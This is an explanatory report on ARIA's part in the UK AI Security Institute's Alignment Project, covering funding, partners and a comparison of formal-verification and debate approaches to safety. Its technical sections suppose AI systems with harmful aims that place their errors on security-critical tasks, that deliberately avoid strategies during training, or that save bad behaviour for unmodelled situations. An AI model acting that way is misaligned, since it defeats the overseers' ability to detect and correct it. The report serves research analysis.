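# ARIA's part in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

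## What is the Alignment Project, and who are ARIA and the AI Security Institute?

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, launched it on 30 July 2025 with support from other governments, public funders, companies, investors and philanthropies. One supporter was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA already had its own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, which funds work on mathematical models and proofs of safety. It announced its commitment of £59 million over four years to the programme in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

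AISI and ARIA were both funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of most British public spending on research. Legally, AISI is part of the department, while ARIA is a separate body that chooses for itself what to fund.

### AI alignment

Suppose a family asks a home assistant program to cut the heating bill, and the program switches the boiler off in January. This lowers the bill as requested, but the family wanted to save money and still stay warm. Alignment research tries to close such gaps between what people ask for, what they want and what a system does. The family would notice this fault within an hour because the house would be cold. Faults are much harder to catch when a system does work that its users cannot easily check, such as writing a large computer program, and harder still when the system is more capable than the people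 overseeing it.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. It adds that methods which work on today's models may fail on later ones, which is the main reason for funding the research early.

The fund uses the word "alignment" broadly. The priority questions in *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's 2025 guidance for applicants, included how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do attempt them from succeeding. Many researchers call the second kind of work "AI control" and treat it as a neighbouring field.

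### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a division of a ministry and has no separate legal existence, so ministers answer for AISI's work and the department's budget pays for it.

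AISI's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Much of its work is testing, and DSIT reported in its 2025–26 annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute also does its own research on safeguards, alignment and control. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

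AISI has little formal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. This does not limit the Alignment Project, because it funds outside researchers who apply.

### ARIA

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* established ARIA as a "body corporate", an organisation that can hold property and make contracts in its own name. Under the Act, ARIA is neither a servant nor an agent of the Crown. The UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022) to the Act describe ARIA as a new type of funding body for ambitious research, with a tolerance to failure. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failing.

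Under the Act, ARIA may make grants and loans, invest in companies, award prizes, and lend or give property. It may also encourage, facilitate and advise, and enter partnerships and joint ventures. It can do all of this outside the United Kingdom too. ARIA could therefore lawfully back a fund such as the Alignment Project with money, expertise or its name.

DSIT is ARIA's sponsor, the British government's term for the department that funds a public body and oversees it for Parliament. The Secretary of State, the minister who heads the department, funds ARIA by grant and appoints its chair. A senior DSIT official observes ARIA's board meetings and attended three of the four in 2025–26, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Each year ARIA's accounts go to the public auditor and then to Parliament.

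Ministers have much less say over the research itself. Under the Act, the Secretary of State may direct ARIA only when he or she considers it necessary or expedient for national security. The Secretary of State may also attach conditions to ARIA's grants, which gives ministers some leverage. But in DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the department and ARIA agreed that ARIA would have "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice", and that ARIA, not ministers, would decide which programmes to run. This promise is weaker than a statutory one because the agreement conveys no legal powers, but ARIA's 2026 accounts still cite the agreement as the basis of the relationship.

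In practice ARIA leaves much of the choice to its programme directors, who are scientists and engineers it hires to design and run programmes. By the end of March 2026 it had 15 programmes and 86 staff.

Except on national security grounds, ministers had no statutory power to order ARIA to join the Alignment Project, a fund run by their own department. ARIA therefore probably joined by its own decision, although the launch documents do not describe how it came to join.

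It also affects how much the public can find out. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand documents from British public bodies, so the public cannot use the Act to ask ARIA for its correspondence or contracts. ARIA's agreement with DSIT does require it to publish the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security is at stake. DSIT is not exempt from the Act and may release what it holds about ARIA. Since AISI is part of DSIT, a request for papers on ARIA's role in the fund would have to go to DSIT.

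### Two budgets

ARIA has much the larger budget of the two, and the gap is widening. DSIT (2025) set out its plans for both bodies in October 2025:

| Financial year | ARIA (£ million) | AISI (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 184 | 66 |
| 2026–27 | 220 | 60 |
| 2027–28 | 300 | 60 |
| 2028–29 | 300 | 60 |
| 2029–30 | 400 | 60 |

In its May 2026 spending estimate, DSIT (2026) confirmed £220.0 million for ARIA in the current year. The department said in October 2025 that AISI's flat budget was meant "to maintain current operations". These figures are limits and plans, and ARIA has so far spent less than its limit. It spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million allowed in 2025–26, and only £30.7 million the year before. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because it moves money between projects as results come in. Both bodies have much smaller budgets than UK Research and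 Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, for which DSIT planned £8.8 billion in 2025–26.

DSIT's position has become less clear since those plans. The government published the AI minister's speech of 12 October 2026, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, names AISI alongside another newly titled department, for digital affairs. Both documents suggest that ministries have been reorganised. But when AISI's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the institute's website on 30 November, the page still placed AISI within DSIT. Whatever has changed since, DSIT contained AISI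 and sponsored ARIA when the Alignment Project launched.

### The launch of July 2025

The fund opened with over £15 million, according to the UK government's press release of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In it, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued that alignment was urgent and under-resourced, and that progress was too slow relative to the development of AI itself. Ministers also saw an economic benefit, because they regarded lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to the use of AI and expected alignment research to lower it.

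Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits so that grant holders could run larger experiments than a university can usually afford. Private funders would also invest venture capital in companies trying to turn alignment research into products. The government gave no figure for this investment and did not say whether the computing credits counted towards the £15 million.

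According to the guidance for applicants, grants would typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, though the partners might consider larger ones. Universities and other academic institutions in any country could apply if they were eligible for money from their own national research funder. Registered non-profits could also apply, as could companies, subject to extra conditions. AISI invited people who had never worked on alignment as well as specialists, because it thought the problem needed ideas from fields such as cognitive science and learning theory. Applications went through DSIT's funding portal, and the first round closed on 10 September 2025.

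Nine partners joined AISI at the launch:

- Governments and public funders: the Canadian AI Safety Institute; the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that works with it; UKRI; and ARIA.
- Companies: AWS and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.
- Philanthropies and investors: Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy; Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that backs new AI safety organisations; and the Safe AI Fund, which invests in start-ups.

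The coalition was international, but its British public members, AISI, UKRI and ARIA, each have a line in the same DSIT research budget.

An advisory board of seven guides the fund's direction and research focus. Its best-known members are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others at the launch were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. The government's list does not show any of them holding a post at ARIA.

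In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced new coalition members, total funding of over £27 million and the first 60 grants, and promised a second round that summer. The second round did not follow as planned. By August 2026, the AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page still listed ARIA as a supporter.

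### Was ARIA a founding partner?

ARIA was in the coalition behind the Alignment Project on its first day. The government's press release of 30 July 2025 names ARIA among the fund's backers and includes a statement of support from one of ARIA's staff. The guidance for the first round, which opened that day, also names ARIA. This is the case for calling ARIA a "founding partner", although the launch announcement does not use that phrase for ARIA or anyone else.

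AISI's February 2026 account is the most useful of the three because AISI wrote it after new members had joined and distinguished them from the original ones. AISI lists ARIA among the partners of July 2025, and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy as new. CIFAR, itself a launch partner, also named ARIA when it advertised the first call for projects in 2025.

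The fund's website is weaker evidence. The AI Security Institute uses the heading "Founding partners" there, but the written list of backers on the same page mixes old and new members, so ARIA's place in that list does not show when it joined.

These lists may be incomplete, since each introduces the partners with the word "including", and the applicants' guidance leaves out CIFAR, which the press release names. ARIA is in every list, and no document from the launch contradicts its membership. It is fair to call ARIA a founding partner in the sense that it publicly backed the fund from the start. The label doesn't indicate the size or kind of its support, and the launch press release gives a figure for only one partner, AWS.

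## What did ARIA contribute to the fund?

ARIA publicly backed the Alignment Project and signed an agreement with AISI in the month the project launched. Its financial contribution, if any, is unknown. The fund's launch papers, the February 2026 announcements and ARIA's 2025–26 annual report give no figure.

In the UK government's launch press release, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said the agency was proud to support the effort. She looked forward to "opportunities to partner" on rigorous mathematical ways to understand advanced AI and provide assurances about it, which she expected to complement Safeguarded AI. She did not mention money, staff or grants, whereas John Davies, a managing director at AWS, said in the same release that his company would provide free cloud computing credits.

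Her statement does explain why ARIA might have wanted to join. Safeguarded AI seeks mathematical proof that a system is safe, and some of the fund's advisers wanted similar results. On the AI Security Institute's website for the fund, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln both praise the fund's search for provable guarantees.

### ARIA's accounts

ARIA's annual report for the year to 31 March 2026, a period that includes the fund's launch and first grants, does not mention the Alignment Project. It lists a "Collaboration agreement with UK AI Safety Institute", AISI's former name, among the milestones for July 2025. It gives no terms, value or purpose for the agreement. The timing suggests a connection with the fund, but two public bodies working on AI safety could have had other reasons to sign an agreement.

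The accounts divide research spending by field and do not list the fund separately. A grant for alignment research would most naturally belong under Mathematics for Safe AI, the field that contains Safeguarded AI. Spending in that field rose from £2.3 million in 2024–25 to £14.6 million in 2025–26. ARIA does not break this down by recipient, so the total could include money for Alignment Project researchers. "Other" research spending was £30,000, less than the fund's smallest usual grant of £50,000.

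ARIA probably made no large payment to AISI before April 2026, judging by its note on related parties (organisations with close ties to ARIA). AISI is part of DSIT, which sponsors ARIA, so a large payment to AISI would count as a related-party transaction. ARIA reports a few material transactions with DSIT and its bodies, and says they relate to grants to the Natural Environment Research Council and the National Physical Laboratory.

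This does not rule out small payments, later payments, or direct payments to researchers. AISI announced the first grants only in February 2026 and planned to pay them in arrears, so even a large contribution might barely appear in the accounts to the end of March. ARIA had also promised £370.4 million in future payments under its existing agreements, which the accounts break down by year but not by programme.

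ARIA could have afforded to contribute. Its underspend in 2025–26 was £31.7 million, more than the fund's eventual total of £27 million.

### Sums from other partners

AWS is contributing credits of up to £5 million, and two other partners have published figures. OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (£5.6 million) and said that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also joined the coalition, was helping to administer it. Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million through CIFAR, all of it for Canadian research.

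Other partners' contributions are also unclear. Schmidt Sciences (2025) said that the coalition planned to direct up to $20 million to research, but did not give its own share. The UK government credited Microsoft with "additional support" in February 2026 without stating an amount. At the launch, Charlotte Deane, who heads one of UKRI's research councils, spoke of coordinating efforts with AISI but named no sum. Because figures are missing for these partners too, the lack of one for ARIA is not evidence that it gave nothing.

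### How a partner could take part

AISI set out the rules of the first round in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). An application went through six steps:

1. The applicant confirmed that their organisation was eligible and sent in an expression of interest. This had up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget.
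2. AISI checked the applicant's eligibility, legal registration and finances. Its "research sponsors", experts assigned to guide applicants, then judged whether the idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. An application had to pass on every count.
3. Each shortlisted applicant spent three to four weeks with a research sponsor, improving the proposal and preparing a detailed budget.
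4. A separate panel assessed the full proposal. Research sponsors could not sit on it, because they might favour projects they had helped to shape. Each funder in the coalition could also score the proposal by its own criteria.
5. A selection board made the final decision.
6. The applicant's institution signed an agreement with "the funder(s)". Payment came monthly in arrears, once the researchers had reported on agreed milestones, although AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

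AISI ran most of this process. A partner such as ARIA could score proposals at the fourth step, and sign the agreement and pay for the work at the sixth. AISI did not name the selection board's members in either document, or say which funders would use their own criteria.

The rules also show that the funders did not pool all their money. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the fund's projects in general. Only some funders would accept applications from companies. Private investors would take a share of any company they backed, while universities and non-profits would receive ordinary grants.

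Canada's contribution shows that a partner could pay for particular projects from its own programme while AISI counted them as part of the fund. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects joined the Alignment Project, each with up to $165,000 a year from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR. Amii, a Canadian AI institute whose researchers won two of the four grants, also says the funding came from that programme (Amii, 2026).

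It is harder to tell who paid for other grants. When the AI Security Institute announced the first 60, it described three at length but did not say which partner was paying for any of them. The three were work at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero on an AI system designed for safety, work led from Yale and MIT on the economics of incentives, and a Stanford project on making AI training more predictable.

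### What form could ARIA's support have taken?

ARIA may have paid cash into the fund. The best evidence is that AISI lists ARIA in a coalition of "government, industry, and philanthropic funders". At the launch, the government also invited new partners to contribute through research grants, computing or venture funding, which suggests that it expected members to bring resources. But AISI may be using "funders" loosely, because the same list includes Renaissance Philanthropy, which OpenAI describes as helping to administer someone else's grant. ARIA's accounts are also evidence against a large early payment to AISI.

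Nothing published suggests that ARIA paid into the fund indirectly, though it is possible. ARIA separately funds Renaissance Philanthropy as one of the "Activation Partners" that help turn ARIA's research into practical results. ARIA describes the partner's work as building networks among British scientists and finding new ways to fund them, and does not connect it with alignment.

ARIA could instead have paid for particular projects itself, as the Canadians did. This would have suited ARIA because its programme directors choose what to fund and could have picked the projects closest to their own work. The accounts would not list such grants separately from the rest of Mathematics for Safe AI, but the recipients' names should still be public because ARIA has to publish who receives its programme funding. None of the fund's announcements identifies a grant as ARIA's.

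There is better evidence that ARIA offered expertise. The July 2025 agreement shows that ARIA had formally arranged to work with AISI, and Ammann's hope of partnering on mathematical methods is consistent with offering expertise. AISI promised grant holders advice from a network of alignment experts and specialists in other fields, which ARIA's staff could have joined. ARIA also had a reason to cooperate, because its annual report lists collaboration with other government initiatives among its safeguards against managing its research too passively. However, without the terms of the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it covered the fund.

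Only ARIA's public endorsement is certain. Some technical cooperation with AISI is likely, while a financial contribution is possible but undocumented.

### The first round and the growth of the fund

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries according to the government. At most 7.5% of all applicants won a grant, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. AISI rejected seven in every eight applicants at the first stage, when its own research sponsors judged short expressions of interest. If ARIA scored any proposals, the rules allowed it to do so only after that stage.

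The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million between July 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the additional £12 million. Microsoft and others supplied the rest, but AISI did not publish how much each gave. ARIA had joined before this growth, so any money it pledged at the launch would have been part of the original £15 million, along with any cash from AISI, Canada and the other early funders.

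It is unclear what these totals include. Davidson lists the AWS credits as an addition to the £15 million, which suggests that the opening figure was mainly cash, but the government's release doesn't settle this. It is also unclear whether the later figure of £27 million covers the whole fund or only the first round. In February 2026 both AISI and the government described the £27 million as "available" while still planning a second round. By August AISI said on its website that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If so, the average award was about £450,000, well within the usual limit of £1 million.

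### The fund and Safeguarded AI's £59 million

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted on the day of the launch that the new fund was small compared with the £59 million that ARIA, a member of the coalition, had set aside for Safeguarded AI, its own approach to AI safety. ARIA's programme was then almost four times the size of the fund, and it is still more than twice the £27 million total. ARIA could pay for the mathematical work it favoured without the fund, which makes a large cash contribution a little less likely.

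The comparison does not directly show ARIA's share of the fund, and the two figures measure different things. ARIA announced the £59 million as a commitment over four years, whereas most of the fund's grants were meant to last two years or less. ARIA has also changed its plans for the £59 million. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, it cancelled a part of the programme in which it had intended to award £18 million to a single non-profit. ARIA actually spent £16.9 million on Mathematics for Safe AI in the two years to March 2026, which is much closer to the size of the fund.

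The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million, a large fund by the standards of alignment research. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main backer, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

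## How does the fund's research compare with ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme?

ARIA and AISI both want stronger evidence of safety than tests can give, and both pay mathematicians to look for it. ARIA designed Safeguarded AI to prove that a particular AI system will behave safely in a mathematically described environment. Much of the theory in the Alignment Project's agenda is about training instead. AISI wants methods that provably reward AI systems for true answers, even when nobody can check the answers directly.

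At the launch, ARIA's Nora Ammann expected the two efforts to complement each other. In principle they do, because each could help with a problem the other has not solved, but neither yet covers the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Safeguarded AI's original design

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the design in a programme thesis in 2024. In it, ARIA criticised the two usual ways of checking a model before release. Standard tests cover a finite list of questions, and users will ask others. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke bad behaviour, but they cannot try everything. ARIA wanted a guarantee that, from any plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a stated limit.

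The plan had five steps:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system will act. People review every change to it, much as programmers review code.
2. They write a specification in the terms of that model. In ARIA's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
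3. Developers train an AI controller for the task, using methods that make its behaviour easier to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
5. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the controller can go into use.

ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Nobody has to trust the AI system that searches for the proof, because a faulty proof would fail the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes the wider family of methods that includes ARIA's design, says the checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. People would have to understand the checker, as well as the world model and specification that it takes as given, but not the controller or the proof.

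### An example with a water tank

The following example is an illustration, not one of ARIA's projects. A controller manages a water tank that starts at level 2 and is unsafe at level 10. At each step, the level rises by one with probability 1/4 and falls by one with probability 3/4. The process stops if the tank empties. How likely is the water ever to reach level 10?

The probabilities are the world model. The certificate is a formula, V(x) = 3^(x−10), which gives each level x a danger score. A checker needs to confirm three facts:

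- The score is never negative.
- The score at level 10 is 1.
- The score never rises on average. A step up triples it and a step down divides it by three, so the average score after one step is (1/4) × 3V(x) + (3/4) × V(x)/3, which equals V(x).

The average score therefore never exceeds its starting value, V(2) = 3^(−8). The score at level 10 is 1, so if the tank reaches that level with probability P, those cases alone add P to the average. This means P is at most 3^(−8), or about 0.00015. The exact probability is slightly lower, about 0.00014.

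These three short checks cover every possible history of the tank, however long, which no set of test runs could do. Mathematicians call this kind of score a supermartingale. ARIA's thesis lists supermartingales among the certificates ARIA hoped to use, and its *Funded projects* includes work on them at the University of Birmingham.

Even a correct proof guarantees the bound only if the model matches the real tank. Suppose a faulty valve makes the real level rise with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. The chance of reaching level 10 is then about 0.003, nearly twenty times the bound. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 5. If the probabilities are right but water keeps flowing in after the tank empties, the level can rise again from zero and is certain to reach 10 eventually.

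### Debate

The fund's agenda starts from a different problem. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, and this fails if the people giving the rewards cannot tell which answers are good. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a judge who could not solve the whole problem can still settle one small dispute within it.

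*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller details until the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use.

Earlier forms of debate had a serious weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, two debaters might be given a huge number that is the product of two primes, neither of which they can find. A quick test shows both that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and assert that each range contains no factor. At least one assertion is false, but the honest debater cannot say which, and so loses even though both know that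 the argument is wrong.

Prover-estimator debate changes the roles to prevent this. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, a person judges directly. The prover earns a reward only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each assertion a 1 in 10 chance of being false. The prover then has no bad estimate to attack, so it gains very little from its trick.

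### What the theorem says

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the prover answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, for example, the prover is right more than 95% of the time. The result has five main assumptions:

- **Ability.** On almost every question, the prover can work out the right answer and the right answers to all the smaller claims.
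- **Stability.** Small errors in the smaller claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × δ. For a conclusion that two-thirds of the studies of a drug support, ρ is 4.
- **Computing power.** The estimator can use more computation than the prover. The amount grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so that number has to be small.
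- **Human judgement.** The person's verdicts in the last round are correct.
- **Training.** The two systems reach an equilibrium, in which neither could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.

The first two are demanding, because each may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. If ε is 0.01, ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is about 4 questions in 100,000.

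A failure of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the prover may be unable to win with a true but delicate argument, but the estimator can still defeat false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the fund's research agenda, describes all existing debate methods as "insufficient in at least some way". AISI asks for versions that need less computing power and protect against systematic human error. Adding more judges might not help with such error, because people tend to share the same biases.

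### The errors that remain

Even a perfect version of this theorem would leave some fraction of cases, denoted ε in AISI's agenda, in which the AI system might be wrong. The theorem limits how many errors there are on average, but does not show which cases they occur in.

An AI system that carries out 10,000 tasks for a company and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes ten errors. If the errors fall at random, most will probably be harmless. But a system with the same error rate and harmful aims might do 9,990 routine tasks perfectly and make its ten errors on the tasks that control the company's security.

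This is why AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how to restrict what AI systems can do in the remaining cases. It warns that average-case arguments give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. It also asks how to keep the error rate at ε when a deployed system encounters situations unlike those in its training.

AISI researchers have proposed, as a partial answer, using such systems only where a few errors cannot do great harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers questions from staff but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, which staff reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. Training continues throughout so that developers can correct bad behaviour before it adds up.

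Buhl and colleagues do not think this argument is strong enough yet. One gap is that an AI system might deliberately avoid certain good strategies during training, so training never reinforces them. The system would then not reach the equilibrium the theorem requires, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

### The two guarantees compared

| | Safeguarded AI's original design | Prover-estimator debate |
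|---|---|---|
| Claim | The probability of an unsafe outcome is below a stated limit | The AI system answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases |
| Object of the proof | One trained controller in one world model | A training game, and systems that reach its equilibrium |
| Main assumptions | The world model covers everything relevant to safety, and the specification captures what people mean by "safe" | The AI system is able enough, its arguments are stable, human verdicts are correct and training succeeds |
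| Main ways to fail | Reality departs from the model, or the specification omits a kind of harm | The system chooses when to err, judges share a bias, or training stops too early |

ARIA's kind of proof deals better with an AI system that has harmful aims. It covers everything the controller might do within the world model, whatever the reason, so the controller could save its bad behaviour only for a situation that the model leaves out. A very capable system might look for one.

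Debate has the advantage where nobody can write a world model or a specification. For example, a company might want to know whether an AI system's research findings are sound. No formula defines sound research, but a person may be able to judge a narrow dispute about one experiment.

### Can a world model be good enough?

The main objection to ARIA's approach is that good enough world models and specifications may be unachievable. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that the method leaves the hard part undone, because developers must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees for its onboard software but not for the landing itself.

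*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on it would hold for every temperature below 50. The reply also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model.

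This reply works for the water tank, but more caution means a weaker bound. The original certificate still holds if the probability of a rise is unknown but at most 1/4. A more cautious engineer could allow for anything up to 1/3 and use the score 2^(x−10). The proof would then cover the faulty valve, but the bound would weaken from 0.015% to about 0.4%. Allowing for anything up to 1/2 would weaken it to 20%, which is probably useless, so caution works best when engineers already know the system fairly well.

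ARIA seems to have recognised this. In its thesis, it looked for early applications that scientists already understood and could predict, such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. People and economies are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead. If that range is wide enough, the guarantee could be too weak to use, as with the tank.

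Small errors in a model also build up over time. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a controller proved safe in that model has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, according to a formula in the 2024 paper. For 1,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to 37%. In the reply, the co-author suggests approving systems for short periods and checking them again before each renewal.

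Specifications raise a similar difficulty. It is easy to state that a tank must not overflow, but much harder to define "harmful advice" for a chatbot. A rough definition may work until a capable system exploits the difference between it and what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI systems could help write and criticise specifications.

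They also argue that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but it does not show that ARIA's assumptions are easier to satisfy than AISI's. Debate needs reliable judges and successful training, but no mathematical description of the environment. The objection is strongest when ARIA's method is applied to general-purpose AI systems, and much weaker when it is applied to a power grid or a factory.

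### How far do the two complement each other?

The fund covers much more than debate. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists fields roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first grants included work on the economics of incentives, and AISI also invited cognitive scientists, whose research could show when human judges make systematic mistakes. Safeguarded AI was narrower because ARIA built it around one design, though it also included a part on social questions, such as who decides which risks are acceptable.

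The two lines of research could help each other in three ways. First, proofs could strengthen debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that mathematical arguments are often unstable, because one wrong step can ruin the conclusion. They suggest that debaters could be required to prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use debate for everything else.

Scalable oversight could also strengthen Safeguarded AI. People have to review the world models and specifications that AI assistants help to write, and these may become too large to check unaided. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA listed scalable oversight among the capabilities it wanted and accepted that the programme's gains from AI would depend partly on how aligned the AI systems were. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

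A gatekeeper could limit the damage in cases that debate doesn't cover. If an AI system controlled a power grid, for example, a verified backup controller could take over before an error became dangerous. This would work only where someone could write an adequate world model. The idea is an inference from the two designs, and neither body has published such a plan.

Well before the fund existed, ARIA promised in its original thesis to contact AISI about possible collaboration before Safeguarded AI began. The technical case for collaboration is good, but combining the two methods would still leave a large gap, because neither offers a guarantee for an AI system that acts freely in a complex human setting where a single error could be catastrophic. One method relies on world models, which can't yet handle such a complicated setting, and the other allows occasional errors, which would be too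 dangerous there.

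## What has linked the two programmes since the launch?

The clearest links between Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project since July 2025 are a few researchers who have worked with both. The programmes themselves have diverged. ARIA has turned Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity, and AISI has dropped the Alignment Project's planned second funding round.

### People and institutions in common

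Yoshua Bengio has the most connections to the two programmes. He became Safeguarded AI's scientific director in 2024, he advises the fund, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the fund's first 60 grants. ARIA's current list of Safeguarded AI's core team does not include him, so he may no longer be its scientific director.

According to the AI Security Institute, LawZero's project involves a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. ARIA's original gatekeeper design had a similar division, but its checker was a short program for formal proofs. LawZero's checker is a trained AI model that communicates with the other component in ordinary language. People can follow such an exchange more easily than a formal proof, but the checker can make mistakes that a proof checker would not. LawZero trains it to have as little agency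 as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

With this grant, the fund is paying an organisation founded by one of its own advisers. AISI's published selection process gave the advisers no part in choosing projects, though the selection board's membership is not public.

Vanessa Kosoy is a second link. ARIA funded her project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, and the Alignment Project's research agenda cites her work. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can infer from data, and AISI made it one of the fund's priority fields. Her project is therefore closer to the fund's interests than most ARIA projects, which concern languages for describing systems and proofs about them. ARIA now marks the project as closed.

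By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who spoke for ARIA at the fund's launch, had succeeded David Dalrymple as Safeguarded AI's programme director, and he had become a technical adviser. She now has more power to form the partnerships she hoped for in 2025. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* shows that she also has a portfolio of small grants for speculative research outside the main programme. Initial grants are worth up to £500,000, about the size of an average Alignment Project award, so ARIA could use them to support alignment research without changing Safeguarded AI.

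The reading list of ARIA's May 2026 thesis includes *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a paper co-written by Shafi Goldwasser, another of the fund's advisers. It describes AI models that learn to prove each answer to a checking program. If the checker is sound, it has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer from any model. This would help with a weakness of debate, which guarantees a limit on the number of errors but doesn't show where they are. The method works only for questions where someone can write such a checker.

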